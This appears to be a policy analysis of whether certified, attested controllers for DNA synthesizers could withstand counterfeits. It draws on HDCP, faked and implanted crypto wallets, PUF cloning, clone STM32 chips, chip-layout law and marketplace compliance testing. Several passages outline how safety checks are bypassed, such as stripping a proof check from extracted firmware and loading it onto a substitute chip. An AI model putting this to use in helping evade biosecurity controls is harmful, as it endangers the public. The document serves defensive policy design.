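The two devices exchange public keys, and both compute the number 105, which they use to encrypt the video. An unlicensed device with an invented private key would compute a different number, and the connection would fail.

In this toy version, anyone who extracts the player's private key can divide 21 by 3 to find the master key. The real master key was a 40-by-40 table of large numbers, so one device's private key was not enough to work it out. But researchers had shown in 2001 that anyone with the private keys of 40 suitable devices could compute the whole table within seconds.

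Once the master key was public, any manufacturer could calculate a new, valid pair of keys for each unlicensed device it made, so revoking one device's keys would not block the others.

Felten nevertheless expected little to change for consumers, because the big electronics companies would go on buying licenses. Intel said it would use its legal options against anyone selling unlicensed devices. Business habits and the law could therefore keep most of the market licensed after the cryptography had failed, but that would not be enough for an authority trying to stop a single dangerous synthesizer.

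Attestation avoids HDCP's mistake if each chip generates its own private key and the authority signs only the matching public key. Someone who extracted the private keys from 40 synthesizers would then be no closer to finding the authority's key. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could still certify any number of fakes, but that key never has to be inside a product, so the authority can keep it offline in a guarded room.

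### Replaced chips in cryptocurrency wallets

Hardware wallets are devices that hold the private keys to a person's cryptocurrency. Counterfeiters can profit by faking them and stealing the currency, and the victims eventually notice.

Kaspersky's *Case study* describes a fake Trezor Model T cryptocurrency wallet that its owner had bought through a classified-ads website. The holographic stickers were intact, and every function worked. Someone had replaced the main chip with a similar one and removed the signature checks from its software. A genuine wallet creates a random recovery phrase, and anyone who has the phrase can reconstruct the owner's keys. The fake picked from 20 phrases that the thieves already knew. If the owner added a password, the wallet used only the password's first character, which left 64 possibilities, including no password. The thieves had at most 20 × 64 = 1,280 combinations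 to try. They waited a month after the first deposit before taking the money.

The wallet displayed a startup software version, 2.0.4, that Trezor had never released. Trezor had skipped that number because of fake devices, according to a public note in its records, but the owner would have had to know to check.

Proper attestation can detect a replaced chip. In April 2026 a Brazilian security specialist living in Shenzhen bought what appeared to be a Ledger Nano S+ from a large Chinese marketplace, at the normal price. He had installed Ledger's software before the package arrived, and it identified the device as a fake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Techie buys fake Ledger Nano S+ hardware crypto wallet*. The device contained a general-purpose chip with its markings scraped off. But the counterfeiters directed buyers to a copy of Ledger's website, which offered a fake app that stole their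 data.

The counterfeiters could not imitate the private key, so they supplied a fake checker. A fake checker could also fool a laboratory that tests a new synthesizer with a program from the dealer, but it should not fool a reagent supplier that gets its software from the authority.

### Implants in wallets from authorized sellers

In October 2026 thieves emptied about 315 accounts of people who had bought Ledger wallets from CryptoBilis, an authorized reseller in Malaysia. *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?* (Zetter, 2026) put the losses at about $102 million. *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft* (Zorz, 2026) had reported a slightly lower figure the day before. Someone had hidden an extra circuit inside the wallets. *Ledger Confirms Hardware Wallet Tampering Amid $86M Crypto Theft Reports* (Ofonagoro, 2026) said these implants could expose recovery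 phrases and bypass authenticity checks.

The hardware researcher Joe Grand had found simpler implants earlier in the year, all in wallets from unauthorized online sellers, and told Ledger about them in March. Zetter reports that the attackers seem to have switched to authorized sellers because customers trust them. A German buyer found implants in two wallets from stores of MediaMarkt, a large electronics chain and authorized reseller.

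Ledger suggested resellers might have bought stock from illegitimate sources or resold wallets that customers had returned. The German buyer doubts this because a store employee told him the wallets were new and that returns go back to Ledger. By December 5, Trezor had found implants in three of its Safe 5 wallets, and Ledger was still investigating cases in Germany and the United Arab Emirates (EconoTimes' *Trezor Identifies Implants in Three Safe 5 Devices* (2026)).

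Nobody has yet established where in the supply chain the tampering happened. Buying from authorized sellers, which the defense industry also relies on, did not protect these customers. Attestation may not help either, because an added circuit doesn't have to replace the genuine chip or copy its key.

### A genuine chip in another device

Sometimes the simplest approach is to reuse a genuine chip elsewhere. Some GE refrigerators dispense water only if they detect a radio tag on an approved filter. In 2020 owners described removing the tag from a genuine GE part and taping it next to the reader so they could use cheaper filters. The refrigerator could not detect that the authentic tag was no longer attached to its original part.

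Cisco's serial-number comparison is a partial defense. If someone moved a security chip from one switch to another, the chip's certificate would still give the old switch's number, which wouldn't match the new switch's. But the new switch's number comes from its own software, which a counterfeiter may be able to alter.

Petrie and Aarne's option of using a single piece of silicon would prevent such a move in an AI chip, but a synthesizer's pumps and valves can't be built into a chip. A designer could instead put a small security chip in each pump, but an owner could replace the pumps.

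### Physically unclonable functions

Someone with the right equipment can read out a stored key, so some designers prefer a physically unclonable function (PUF), which derives the key from manufacturing variations whenever the chip needs it. One common type uses SRAM cells, most of which start up as the same 0 or 1 each time, in a pattern that differs from chip to chip. The chip corrects the few cells that vary and turns the pattern into a key, which exists only while the power is on.

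Physically unclonable functions, which identify a chip by tiny variations from manufacturing, can sometimes be cloned despite their name. In 2013 researchers in Berlin read the startup pattern of one chip and used an ion beam to alter a second chip until it produced the same pattern. Few counterfeiters have the equipment or skill to do this, and the method copies only one chip at a time.

Another type, the arbiter PUF, answers challenges directly. Two copies of a signal race through a series of stages, often 64. Each bit of the challenge determines whether their paths cross at one stage, and the answer is 0 or 1 depending on which copy arrives first. With 64 stages, there are 2⁶⁴ possible challenges, or about 18 billion billion, so nobody could record all the answers.

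An attacker doesn't need to. The delays along the paths simply add up, so the answer depends only on whether

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₆₅*x*₆₅

is above or below zero. Each *x* is +1 or −1, and anyone can calculate it from the challenge. Each *w* is a fixed property of the chip. Someone who estimates those 65 numbers can predict the answer to almost any challenge.

Machine learning is well suited to that task. In 2010 Ulrich Rührmair and colleagues trained a model on about 18,000 answers from a simulated arbiter PUF. Training took less than a second, and the model predicted 99.9 percent of new answers correctly. Combining the outputs of six such circuits made the attack much slower, but 200,000 answers and 31 hours of computing were enough to reach 99 percent accuracy. The group later succeeded with data from real chips.

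These attacks need many answers to learn from, so they don't work on a PUF that only generates an internal key and never sends its output off the chip. Balla and colleagues' ledger and Petrie and Aarne's enclosure both rely on PUFs, so their security depends partly on which kind of PUF an engineer chooses.

### Individual keys and revocation

Defenders of cryptographic identity can reply that a scheme doesn't have to be perfect. If every device has its own key, an attacker who extracts one key can impersonate only one device, and the authority can revoke that device's certificate.

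Reagent suppliers would be well placed to notice copied keys. The owner of a board with a duplicate serial number may never look the number up, but every reagent order would include an attestation. If a counterfeiter put one extracted key in 50 synthesizers, suppliers who shared their records would soon see what looked like one machine ordering for 50 laboratories. To avoid this, the counterfeiter would have to extract a new key for each fake, which could make the business unprofitable.

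This defense works less well when an attack succeeds against a whole model. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on servers that are supposed to keep data secret even from their owners. Using less than $1,000 of equipment connected to a server's memory, they extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. With the keys, they could forge attestations and undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside what their products are meant to withstand. A mandate could not make that exception, because the person most likely to attack a certified device is its owner, who has physical access to it.

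If 10,000 synthesizers shared such a flaw, revoking all their certificates would stop work in thousands of honest laboratories, but leaving them valid would let anyone who could repeat the attack supply look-alikes with working identities. The authority could limit the harm by approving several independent designs, so that one flaw would not affect every laboratory.

### Open designs and proofs of boot code

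Another answer is to make the root of trust, the small component that starts first and verifies the rest, simple and public. OpenTitan, which Google launched with partners in 2019, publishes the full design of a security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia began in 2022, is an open design for a block that chipmakers build into their own processors. Nvidia's involvement makes Caliptra a natural candidate for certified AI hardware.

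Publishing a design lets outsiders look for flaws before an attacker exploits them. The Trezor Safe 7 wallet contains TROPIC01, a security chip that its makers left open to inspection. In June 2026 Ledger's laboratory found a vulnerability in the chip and published the finding jointly with the chipmaker (Castro (2026), in *Ledger Donjon Discloses Vulnerability in Trezor TROPIC 01 Chip*). Trezor said customers' money was safe because a successful attack on that chip alone would not reveal the PIN or give access to funds. Ledger competes with Trezor and had a reason to exaggerate the flaw, but that would have been hard to do because the chipmaker confirmed it. By comparison, the flaw in the Cisco switches seems to have become public only because someone had already used it to make counterfeits.

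A buyer would still have to trust the factory to follow the open design, or destroy some chips to inspect them.

Proofs can go further than inspection by ruling out whole classes of mistakes. In 2021 a team mostly from Microsoft published DICE*, a machine-checked implementation of a standard way to give devices an identity. Under this standard, the device combines a secret with a fingerprint of the software about to run to produce that software's key. Altered software gets a different key, so it can't pass as the original. In 2024 researchers at MIT and New York University published more ambitious proofs about small signing devices, including one built on OpenTitan's processor core. These proofs ran from the specification down to the circuit and covered timing leaks, but not leaks through power consumption or other physical effects. AI's recent progress in proving theorems should greatly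 reduce the work such proofs require.

Whether a proof would have stopped the Cisco counterfeiters depends on its assumptions. If it had allowed for an attacker who could change data after the device checked it but before the device used it, the proof would have failed and exposed the flaw. If it had assumed that memory always returns what the manufacturer put there, it could have shown that the startup code was correct, and the extra circuit board would still have worked. Omohundro's plan to model what attackers can do would face the same difficulty.

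### Devices that nobody checks

Verified code, an unbreakable PUF and a perfect revocation list help only if someone requests an attestation from the device. A Catalyst switch gives Cisco's 2022 proof of identity only if its owner types the command to request it. The IT company that bought the counterfeits had no reason to suspect them until they stopped working.

A buyer willing to use an uncertified device will not run the command that checks its identity, and an owner who builds a synthesizer controller without a security chip has no identity to forge or key to extract. Among reagent suppliers, those that sell the modified DNA letters used in synthesizers are best placed to require attestation, because these chemicals have few other uses. If even one of them didn't require it, the owner could buy there.

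## Clone microcontrollers and legal substitutes

Anyone building a synthesizer controller without a security chip would probably start with a microcontroller, a one-chip computer whose firmware switches parts such as pumps and valves on and off. Hobbyists can buy a board with a capable microcontroller for a few dollars.

Many popular chips have rivals that fit the same place on a circuit board. According to the electronics blog BlaatSchaap, for example, many manufacturers make compatible versions of the 555 timer and the 7400 series of logic chips. This practice is known as second sourcing. A text from a dispute between Intel and AMD, reproduced in AMD's *Form 10-Q*, describes it as common in the industry and good for competition. The second company may get the technology from the original maker or work out the design itself.

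### Pin, register and firmware compatibility

A pin-compatible chip has the same package as the original, and its pins have the same functions. An installer can solder it onto the existing board but may have to write new firmware. For example, the GD32VF103 from the Chinese company GigaDevice fits the same footprint as the company's older GD32F103 but has a different kind of processor. According to the seller JLink Technology, it can't run programs compiled for the older chip.

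Registers are small storage locations through which firmware controls the rest of the chip. To open a valve, the firmware might write a 1 to a register at a fixed address, which puts a voltage on the pin wired to that valve. The valve stays shut if a substitute chip has that register at another address. If the registers match, a programmer can reuse most of the source code, perhaps adjust some timings, and recompile it.

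A firmware-compatible chip runs the finished program unchanged. It needs the same instructions, registers and memory layout as the original, and close enough timing. The installer needs only a copy of the program and doesn't have to understand it.

| Level | Same board? | Same source code? | Same compiled program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Pin and register | Yes | Mostly | Not necessarily |
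| Firmware, in the same package | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the proof check is part of a synthesizer's firmware, a firmware-compatible substitute chip will still perform it. The substitute becomes a look-alike when someone loads a program without the check. A certified chip could prevent this by accepting only firmware signed by its maker, but the maker of a substitute has no reason to include that restriction.

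### The STM32F103 and its imitators

The STM32F103, which the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics (ST) introduced in 2007, is one of the most imitated microcontrollers. BlaatSchaap compared it with six Chinese chips whose makers had borrowed its part number but put their own letters in front. The figures come mostly from the makers' datasheets:

| Chip | Maker | Top speed (MHz) | Supply voltage |
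|---|---|---|---|
| STM32F103 | STMicroelectronics | 72 | 2.0–3.6 |
| GD32F103 | GigaDevice | 108 | 2.6–3.6 |
| APM32F103 | Apex Microelectronics, now Geehy | 96 | 2.0–3.6 |
| CS32F103, or CKS32F103 | China Key System (CKS) | 72 | 2.0–3.6 |
| HK32F103 | Hangshun | 96 | 2.0–5.5 |
| BLM32F103 | BetterLife | 108 | 2.5–5.5 |
| MM32F103 | MindMotion | 168 | 2.0–5.5 |

The blogger BlaatSchaap found that the MM32 sets its clock through different registers, so ST's code won't run on it without changes. The GD32 is much closer to the original, but it won't work in a device that runs on 2.0 volts. The GD32 and HK32 also failed a later test of I²C, a common two-wire link between chips, while the APM32, the CS32 and the CH32 (another compatible chip) passed. BlaatSchaap acknowledged that the test wiring may not have met the I²C specification. Even so, a board that worked with ST's chip could fail with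 a supposedly identical one.

*One Exploit to Rule them All?* (2020) looked inside ST's chip and five replacements from Apex, CKS and GigaDevice. It concluded that all five were new designs and probably did not rely on stolen design data. ST's die measures 3.3 by 3.3 millimeters. The APM32's measures 3.0 by 2.6 and the CKS32's 2.7 by 2.6, so neither is simply a shrunken copy.

GigaDevice's design is the most distinctive. ZeptoBars' *GD32F103CBT6* (2016) found two dies in the package, one for the processor and one for flash memory, which was GigaDevice's original business. The chip copies its program from the flash into faster memory and runs it there. This helps it outperform ST's chip at the same clock speed, but probably makes it start more slowly.

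*One Exploit to Rule them All?* found that two of the replacements contained copies of ST's bootloader, the permanent program that loads firmware into the chip. An angry trade article, *Ninestar's Toner Cloning Was Just the Beginning* (2026), accuses Geehy of pirating the bootloader. A chip can therefore contain an unlawful program even if its circuit is lawful.

The same study extracted the complete firmware from all six chips, including ST's, with cheap equipment. If a certified synthesizer used a chip like these, its owner could copy the firmware, remove the proof check, and load the result onto a substitute costing a few dollars. An authority would have to require a much better protected chip.

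### The same die under two names

Some sellers print ST's name on these chips. *Cheap Bluepill, very likely it has fake STM32 right ?* (Noopy, 2020) describes opening two chips marked as STM32s and finding a CKS32 in one and an HK32 in the other. On ST's support forum, machinist (2021) reported a counterfeit whose engraving looked right without a microscope. The chip did not work with an external clock, ST said its built-in date code was invalid, and an X-ray showed a different die.

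A CKS32 labeled with CKS's name is a functional substitute, but one labeled with ST's name is a counterfeit, like the cloned USB chips that carried the brand of the Scottish company FTDI. The two may contain identical silicon and be equally useful to someone who wants a controller without a proof check.

A seller can also advertise the wrong chip even when the chip itself is correctly marked. A writer for Hackaday ordered boards advertised with an STM32 from a large German reseller and received boards with a clearly marked CH32. The reseller admitted knowing about the substitution. The chip's identification number differed from ST's, and the writer's programming tool reported an error. Changing one line in a settings file fixed the error, and a simple test program written for the STM32 then ran without trouble.

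### Substitutes during the 2021–2022 shortage

The chip shortage gave manufacturers a reason to try these substitutes. In July 2022, CNX Software's *Geehy APM32F103 clone of STM32F103 MCU has been tested to work* reported steeply rising prices and waits of a year or more for most STM32 chips. One user who replaced the STM32F103 with the APM32 said the board, code, testing and production stayed the same. Another switched to a GD32 and had many kinds of problems.

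A reader replied that one person could hardly test such a claim, because the chip has hundreds of registers with endless combinations of settings. This is a fair objection for a manufacturer that has to guarantee its product, but it matters less to someone modifying one synthesizer, who only needs the functions that the synthesizer uses.

These individual stories don't show how many manufacturers switched. But sellers clearly saw an opportunity, and still advertise to buyers who can't get ST's chip. JLink Technology's *GD32F103 vs STM32F103* recommends the GD32 when the original is scarce or too expensive. It says buyers can keep the same circuit board but should recompile their code. A manufacturer can make this switch openly, without a broker or a forged label.

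### What the law forbids

Trademark law lets CKS make a chip that does the same job as ST's, as long as CKS doesn't sell it under ST's logo. To block the chip altogether, ST would need some right over the design itself.

The US Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 (GovInfo, *Title 17*) protects a chip's layout, the three-dimensional arrangement of its circuits. Protection lasts ten years, to the end of the calendar year. If ST first sold the STM32F103 in 2007, protection for the original layout expired at the end of 2017. The act also lets competitors reproduce a protected layout to study it, and use what they learn in an original layout of their own. The owner's exclusive rights cover copying, importing and distributing, so someone who only uses an infringing chip in a synthesizer doesn't violate them.

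In *Brooktree v. AMD* (1992), which Justia reproduces, a federal appeals court distinguished lawful study of a chip from copying. AMD wanted to make a chip compatible with one of Brooktree's. Its designer photographed Brooktree's chip but counted eight transistors in each memory cell instead of ten, then spent about six months on eight-transistor designs that didn't work. Within a week of looking at the chip again, he had a working design with ten transistors arranged as in Brooktree's. AMD offered two and a half years of paperwork and more than $3 million in costs as proof of independent work. The court upheld the verdict against AMD because the jury could reasonably have decided that the paperwork recorded AMD's failures and that AMD had then copied the cell. AMD could lawfully have drawn its own layout to do the same job.

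Another appeals court reached a similar result in *Altera Corp. v. Clear Logic, Inc* (Hug and Rymer, 2005). Altera sold chips that customers could program. Clear Logic used the file a customer had made with Altera's software to produce a cheaper, non-programmable replacement. The jury found that Clear Logic had copied the arrangement of Altera's circuits, and the court upheld $30.6 million in damages. But Judge Rymer wrote separately to stress that the act does not protect what a chip does.

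Clear Logic also lost because Altera's license allowed customers to use the software only to program Altera's chips. ST's license seems to have a similar term, according to wording quoted by a CNX Software reader. A synthesizer maker could write such a license too, and sue companies that sold substitute boards to run its software. The license would not help against a company that wrote its own software.

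Patents can protect how a chip works, but they normally expire 20 years after filing. Any that ST filed before the STM32F103's launch should have expired by the end of 2027. *Reverse Engineering* (Samuelson and Scotchmer, 2002) describes *Bonito Boats*, a Supreme Court case about boat hulls, which held that states can't ban a method of copying products that no patent protects. The Court called reproducing a functional feature of such a product "legitimate competitive activity". A pinout is functional because a chip with different pins wouldn't work on the board, so matching one is generally lawful.

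Other countries have similar rules on layouts. The Washington Treaty of 1989, published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, permits reverse engineering that leads to an original layout. The trade agreement in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Appendix S* requires World Trade Organization members to follow most of the treaty, including that provision.

Chipmakers that have rights may still lose in court. The American company Microchip sued a rival microcontroller maker, Shanghai Haier, for copyright infringement in 2007. After six years of disputes, a Shanghai court rejected all of Microchip's claims, according to *Shanghai IC Firm Prevails in Copyright Case*, a report from China's intellectual property office (CNIPA). Haier had meanwhile persuaded the authorities to cancel one of Microchip's key patents, according to CNIPA's *Striking back*.

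### Banning a function instead of a fake

Anti-counterfeiting law could remove a CKS32 marked with ST's logo from the market, but not the same chip marked with its maker's own name. A certified-hardware mandate would need a law that bans the sale or use of uncertified devices because of what they do. United States law, for example, bans the marketing and use of radio jammers, regardless of who made them or whether their circuits are original.

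It is harder to say what function a mandate should ban. A law covering any chip that can operate pumps and valves from a stored program would cover every chip in the table, but the same chips can also run toys, printers and washing machines. GigaDevice alone has shipped more than 1.3 billion microcontrollers, according to *GigaDevice microcontrollers*, a page by the distributor Macnica. Even if a country had 10,000 synthesizers, each with one GD32, GigaDevice would have shipped more than 130,000 chips for every synthesizer.

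A threshold on computing speed could exempt harmless chips if the dangerous ones were much faster, as they are in AI. An Nvidia H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ AI calculations per second, more than ten million times as many as an STM32F103, so a threshold could exempt every microcontroller on the market. This doesn't work for synthesizer controllers, because even the slowest chip in the table is fast enough to open and close the valves.

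Critics can go further and argue that no definition of a dangerous general-purpose chip will work, because a chip's function depends on its program and wiring. An STM32 from a washing machine can control a synthesizer once someone connects it to the pumps and loads the right firmware. Cory Doctorow made the general point in his 2012 essay on computers and their owners that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones a regulator objects to.

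Supporters of a mandate can answer that the law needs to control only certain machines, not chips. It could forbid anyone to sell, own or run a machine that builds DNA from a digital sequence unless a certified controller operates it. An inspector could then judge the machine by what it makes, regardless of who made its microcontroller. This approach seems better to me.

The law would still need careful drafting. A limit based on the length of the DNA strand would exempt machines that make only short pieces, but laboratories routinely join short pieces into longer ones. A dealer might also sell a synthesizer without a controller for the buyer to fit with a cheap board, so the law would have to cover incomplete machines. The same problem has come up in American gun law, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that treats some build-it-yourself kits as guns.

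Machines are hardest to regulate when dangerous and harmless ones share nearly all their parts. A reader of smdprutser.nl, a blog that tested GigaDevice's chips, wanted GD32s to repair toy quadcopters' flight controllers, which ran open-source software. A mandate for military drones would have to exempt those toys by weight, range or payload, and someone could still put a toy's controller into a larger drone.

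## False compliance marks and online marketplaces

Buyers, dealers and customs officers would need a way to tell a legal machine from an illegal one if a law required certified controllers. With ordinary electronics, they mostly look for a compliance mark, a printed sign that a product meets a legal or private standard. Three of the best known are CE in Europe, FCC in the United States, and UL, a private mark used mainly in North America.

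### How the three marks work

The letters CE are the manufacturer's own statement that a product meets EU rules. No central body grants permission to use them, as the European Union's *CE marking* explains. Where the law allows self-assessment, the manufacturer checks its own product, signs a declaration and prints the letters. Riskier products, such as many medical devices, need an assessment by an independent organization called a notified body, whose four-digit number appears beside the letters. The manufacturer must keep its technical documents for at least ten years and show them to the authorities on request, but it can sell an ordinary phone charger without anyone outside the company checking the design. The mark is also easy to forge because the EU offers the official artwork as a free download.

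The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio in the United States, is mainly concerned with interference. The FCC's *Approval Guide* describes two procedures. Devices that are more likely to interfere with radio services, such as phones, need certification:

1. A laboratory that the FCC recognizes tests the device.
2. A private certification body, also recognized by the FCC, reviews the results.
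3. If the device complies, the certification body issues a grant and posts it in a public database, where anyone can look up the FCC ID printed on the device.

For many other devices, the manufacturer or importer only has to make a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity. In 2025 it could use a laboratory the FCC had not recognized, and according to CustomsMobile's *Supplier's Declaration of Conformity*, it had to send the FCC a sample or data only if the agency asked.

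UL is a safety company that began as Underwriters Laboratories in 1894. It tests product samples for dangers such as fire and electric shock. If they pass, its inspectors make unannounced visits to the factory, typically four times a year, to check that it is still making the product UL tested. American law doesn't generally require the UL mark on consumer goods, but many retailers do.

A self-declared CE mark depends most on trust in the seller, followed closely by the FCC's declaration procedure, and a UL mark depends on it least. This ranking applies only to companies that follow the procedures. A counterfeiter who prints a UL mark skips the tests and factory visits, so a forged UL mark provides no more assurance than a forged CE mark.

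Copying an FCC ID is even safer for a counterfeiter than copying a serial number, because the ID identifies a model, and a million devices with the same ID may all be genuine.

### What test purchases found

A product can have a false mark, fail a safety test, or both. The studies of online purchases measured different combinations of these, and none used a random sample of all products on sale.

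UL (2016) tested 400 iPhone adapters that it already knew were counterfeit. All had unauthorized UL marks, and they came from six countries, according to Gizmodo Australia. One test put a high voltage across the insulation that separates the wall socket from the phone, and only three adapters passed. Another measured how much current could leak through to the user, and 12 leaked enough to electrocute someone.

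The 99 percent failure rate applies only to known fakes, so it doesn't show how many chargers on sale are dangerous. UL sells certification, so it benefits when people worry about uncertified chargers, but that interest is unlikely to explain 397 failures out of 400. The makers had copied the adapter's appearance but left out most of its internal protection.

The British consumer group Which? bought a fake Apple charger whose makers had likewise copied what a buyer would notice. The charger failed every electrical safety test and contained a lump of modeling clay, apparently there to give it a reassuring weight.

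GAO investigators had earlier bought fake military parts. For a 2018 report, they used undercover identities to buy 47 consumer items from third-party sellers on five websites, including Amazon, Walmart and eBay. The sellers had average customer ratings above 90 percent and shipped from American addresses, according to the Springfield News-Sun. The brand owners examined the items and judged 20 counterfeit.

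The 43 percent counterfeit rate is weak evidence about electronics. GAO reported that one of the ten phone chargers it tested was counterfeit, compared with all 13 cosmetics and none of the 15 pairs of shoes. Even if GAO had picked the chargers at random, the true rate for chargers could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. GAO checked whether the chargers were authentic but did not test their safety.

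In 2020, European consumer groups reported that 66 percent of 250 products from online marketplaces had failed safety tests. Some of the smoke and carbon monoxide alarms didn't detect the smoke or gas. These alarms are a close analogy for a look-alike synthesizer because they seem to work until the safety function is needed.

In 2025, groups from Belgium, Denmark, France and Germany tested 162 products from the Chinese marketplaces Temu and Shein. More than two-thirds broke EU rules, including nearly all of the 54 USB chargers. But the groups considered only about a quarter of the 162 products potentially dangerous, because a product can break the rules just by lacking a label.

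In the largest test, customs officers and product-safety authorities across the EU checked 20,000 toys and small electronic devices, and more than half did not meet EU standards, according to the European Commission's *Large scale EU customs control action* (2026). Laboratories then tested a selection of them and found 84 percent of that selection dangerous. The checks took place between April and June 2025 and concentrated on Shein, Temu, AliExpress and Amazon, which together accounted for more than 90 percent of small parcels entering the EU (Stieffatre, in *EU market is still facing an upsurge in non-compliant small packages*).

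| Products | How the testers chose them | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 iPhone adapters, 2016 | Known counterfeits with false UL marks | Electrical safety | 397 failed the insulation test |
| 10 phone chargers, 2018 | A type that counterfeiters often copy | Authenticity | 1 counterfeit |
| 250 marketplace products, 2020 | Types that consumer groups selected | Safety | 66 percent failed |
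| 162 Temu and Shein products, 2025 | Three types, including chargers | Compliance with EU rules | More than two-thirds failed |
| 20,000 toys and small electronics, 2025 | Mainly parcels from four marketplaces | Compliance with EU rules | More than half failed |
| Part of those 20,000 | Selected for laboratory tests | Danger to users | 84 percent dangerous |

The 84 percent figure shouldn't be applied to all 20,000 products, let alone to everything in Europe's parcels, because officials presumably sent the more worrying ones to the laboratories. The studies also don't show how often a CE mark is false. Still, too many different testers found too many failures to blame on a few bad sellers. Self-declared CE marks don't keep dangerous chargers off the large marketplaces.

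### Parcels, distant sellers and reappearing listings

Customs officers can check only a tiny fraction of the items that enter the EU. In 2025 they checked 387,588 of nearly six billion, or 65 per million, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU customs*. The rate was 203 per million in 2022. It fell because imports quadrupled, even though officers did more checks.

Suppose a seller posts 1,000 dangerous chargers to 1,000 customers. If officers checked parcels at random at the 2025 rate, they would have about a 6 percent chance of checking even one of the chargers. Officers do better because they target suspicious goods, but seizing a parcel costs the seller only one charger worth a few euros, whereas seizing a container may remove thousands.

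The EU's controls also vary by country. In 2024 the strictest member state stopped 175 products per million and the most lenient stopped 0.1, according to The Brussels Times' *Only 82 per million products entering EU are checked for compliance*. The Commission would not name the most lenient country, because dishonest traders would send everything there. A mandate covering several countries would have the same weakness, since a synthesizer that got through one border could then move freely among them.

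Tracing a bad charger to its seller often doesn't help, because the seller may have no office or assets in the buyer's country. The Council of the EU's *EU action on the influx of small parcels* reports that 91 percent of low-value parcels entering the EU in 2024 came from China. EU law requires most CE-marked products to have a responsible company or person inside the EU, but a seller who fakes the mark can just as easily print a false address.

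Swedish test results suggest that the type of seller matters. The Swedish Chemicals Agency analyzed 139 toys, electronics and other products and found illegal levels of chemicals in 72 percent of those from drop-shipping stores, which pass orders on to a supplier that ships directly to the customer. The figure was 64 percent for marketplaces and 26 percent for ordinary online shops. The agency tested for chemicals, not electrical safety, and chose product categories with known problems. An ordinary shop buys its own stock and can lose money on it, which may explain part of the difference.

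Taking down a listing may not stop the seller. In November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Temu's controls were too weak. When Temu closed a store, the trader could carry on through other stores. Temu also asked for test reports on only a very small share of products and often didn't check those it received, according to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026). Temu can still contest these findings.

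### Whether the marketplace is responsible

If nobody can reach the seller, an injured customer or a regulator may turn to the marketplace. Marketplaces have long argued that they only connect buyers with sellers, and American courts disagree about whether that is true of Amazon.

In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court ruled that a woman severely burned when a replacement laptop battery exploded could sue Amazon under strict liability, which doesn't require proof of negligence. A seller in Hong Kong had supplied the battery, but Amazon had stored it, taken the payment and shipped it. The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), after a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control. The Chinese seller never answered the lawsuit. Amazon had stored and shipped the remote, but the court held that Amazon was not a "seller" under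 Texas law because it had never owned the remote.

In July 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided that Amazon was a "distributor" of goods it stored and shipped for other sellers, and was therefore responsible for recalling the dangerous ones. The case involved more than 400,000 items, including carbon monoxide detectors that didn't sound an alarm and hair dryers without protection against electrocution. Amazon had already warned customers and given them credits, and argued that it was acting as a logistics company. It sued the commission in March 2025.

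In the EU, the Digital Services Act protects a marketplace from liability for an illegal product if it doesn't know about the product, or acts quickly once it does. The largest marketplaces must also assess and reduce the risk of illegal products. A new EU directive on product liability covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. Under it, a marketplace can be liable for a defective product if it led consumers to believe it was the supplier and then fails to identify a responsible company in the EU.

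### What regulators have changed

In October 2025 the FCC announced that online retailers had removed several million listings for prohibited electronics. Some of the products were on a list of equipment banned on national security grounds, and others had never received FCC authorization, according to The Star's *Major US online retailers remove listings for millions of prohibited Chinese electronics* (2025). The FCC's *Chairman Carr Announces Initial Success of "Operation Clean Carts"* (2025) describes the retailers' promise to screen for such products with software and staff.

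This shows that large marketplaces can remove products quickly when a regulator presses them. The FCC did not say how many devices people had bought through those listings or how many of the listings later returned, so the effect on sales is unknown. The retailers also had a list of brands and models to search for, and a synthesizer board listed as a general-purpose valve controller would be much harder to find.

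The FCC has also acted against test laboratories. By April 2026 it had denied recognition to 23 of them or moved to withdraw it, under rules against control by foreign adversaries (FCC, 2026). In June it began proceedings against a laboratory that had apparently given false test results, willfully and repeatedly (FCC, 2026). In October it voted to exclude every laboratory in China, starting in December 2028, along with those in other countries that don't accept results from American laboratories.

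Most of this campaign concerns who owns a laboratory or where it is, and only the June case is about false results. Chinese laboratories tested 82 percent of devices for the American market in 2025 and laboratories in the United States about 4 percent, according to *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026). To replace them, laboratories outside China would have to test more than five times as many devices as they do now. The FCC offers faster reviews for devices tested by trusted laboratories, which may encourage those laboratories to expand. An authority planning a mandate would need enough approved laboratories before the rule took effect. Otherwise, a certification backlog would create the kind of shortage that sends buyers to brokers.

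Governments have also ended customs exemptions that favored small parcels. The United States ended its duty exemption for packages worth up to $800 in May 2025 for Chinese goods and in August for goods from other countries. Postal traffic to the country fell by about 80 percent within a week of the August change, largely because many foreign postal services suspended deliveries while they worked out how to collect the duty. In July 2026 the EU began charging €3 for each type of item in parcels worth up to €150.

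The EU duty nearly doubles the price of a €4 charger but adds only 2 percent to the price of a €140 circuit board. It may reduce the number of cheap parcels, which would let officers check a larger share of the rest, but the duty is the same whether a charger is safe or dangerous. A planned customs reform should do more, because it will make platforms and sellers the official importers, responsible for the safety of the goods they send.

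The Commission has also started to fine marketplaces. In May 2026 it fined Temu €200 million for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products. An independent organization bought products from Temu for the investigation, and a "very high percentage" of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, according to Europe Direct's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). In October the Commission accepted Temu's improvement plan, which gives the company four months to produce an interim assessment (The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026)).

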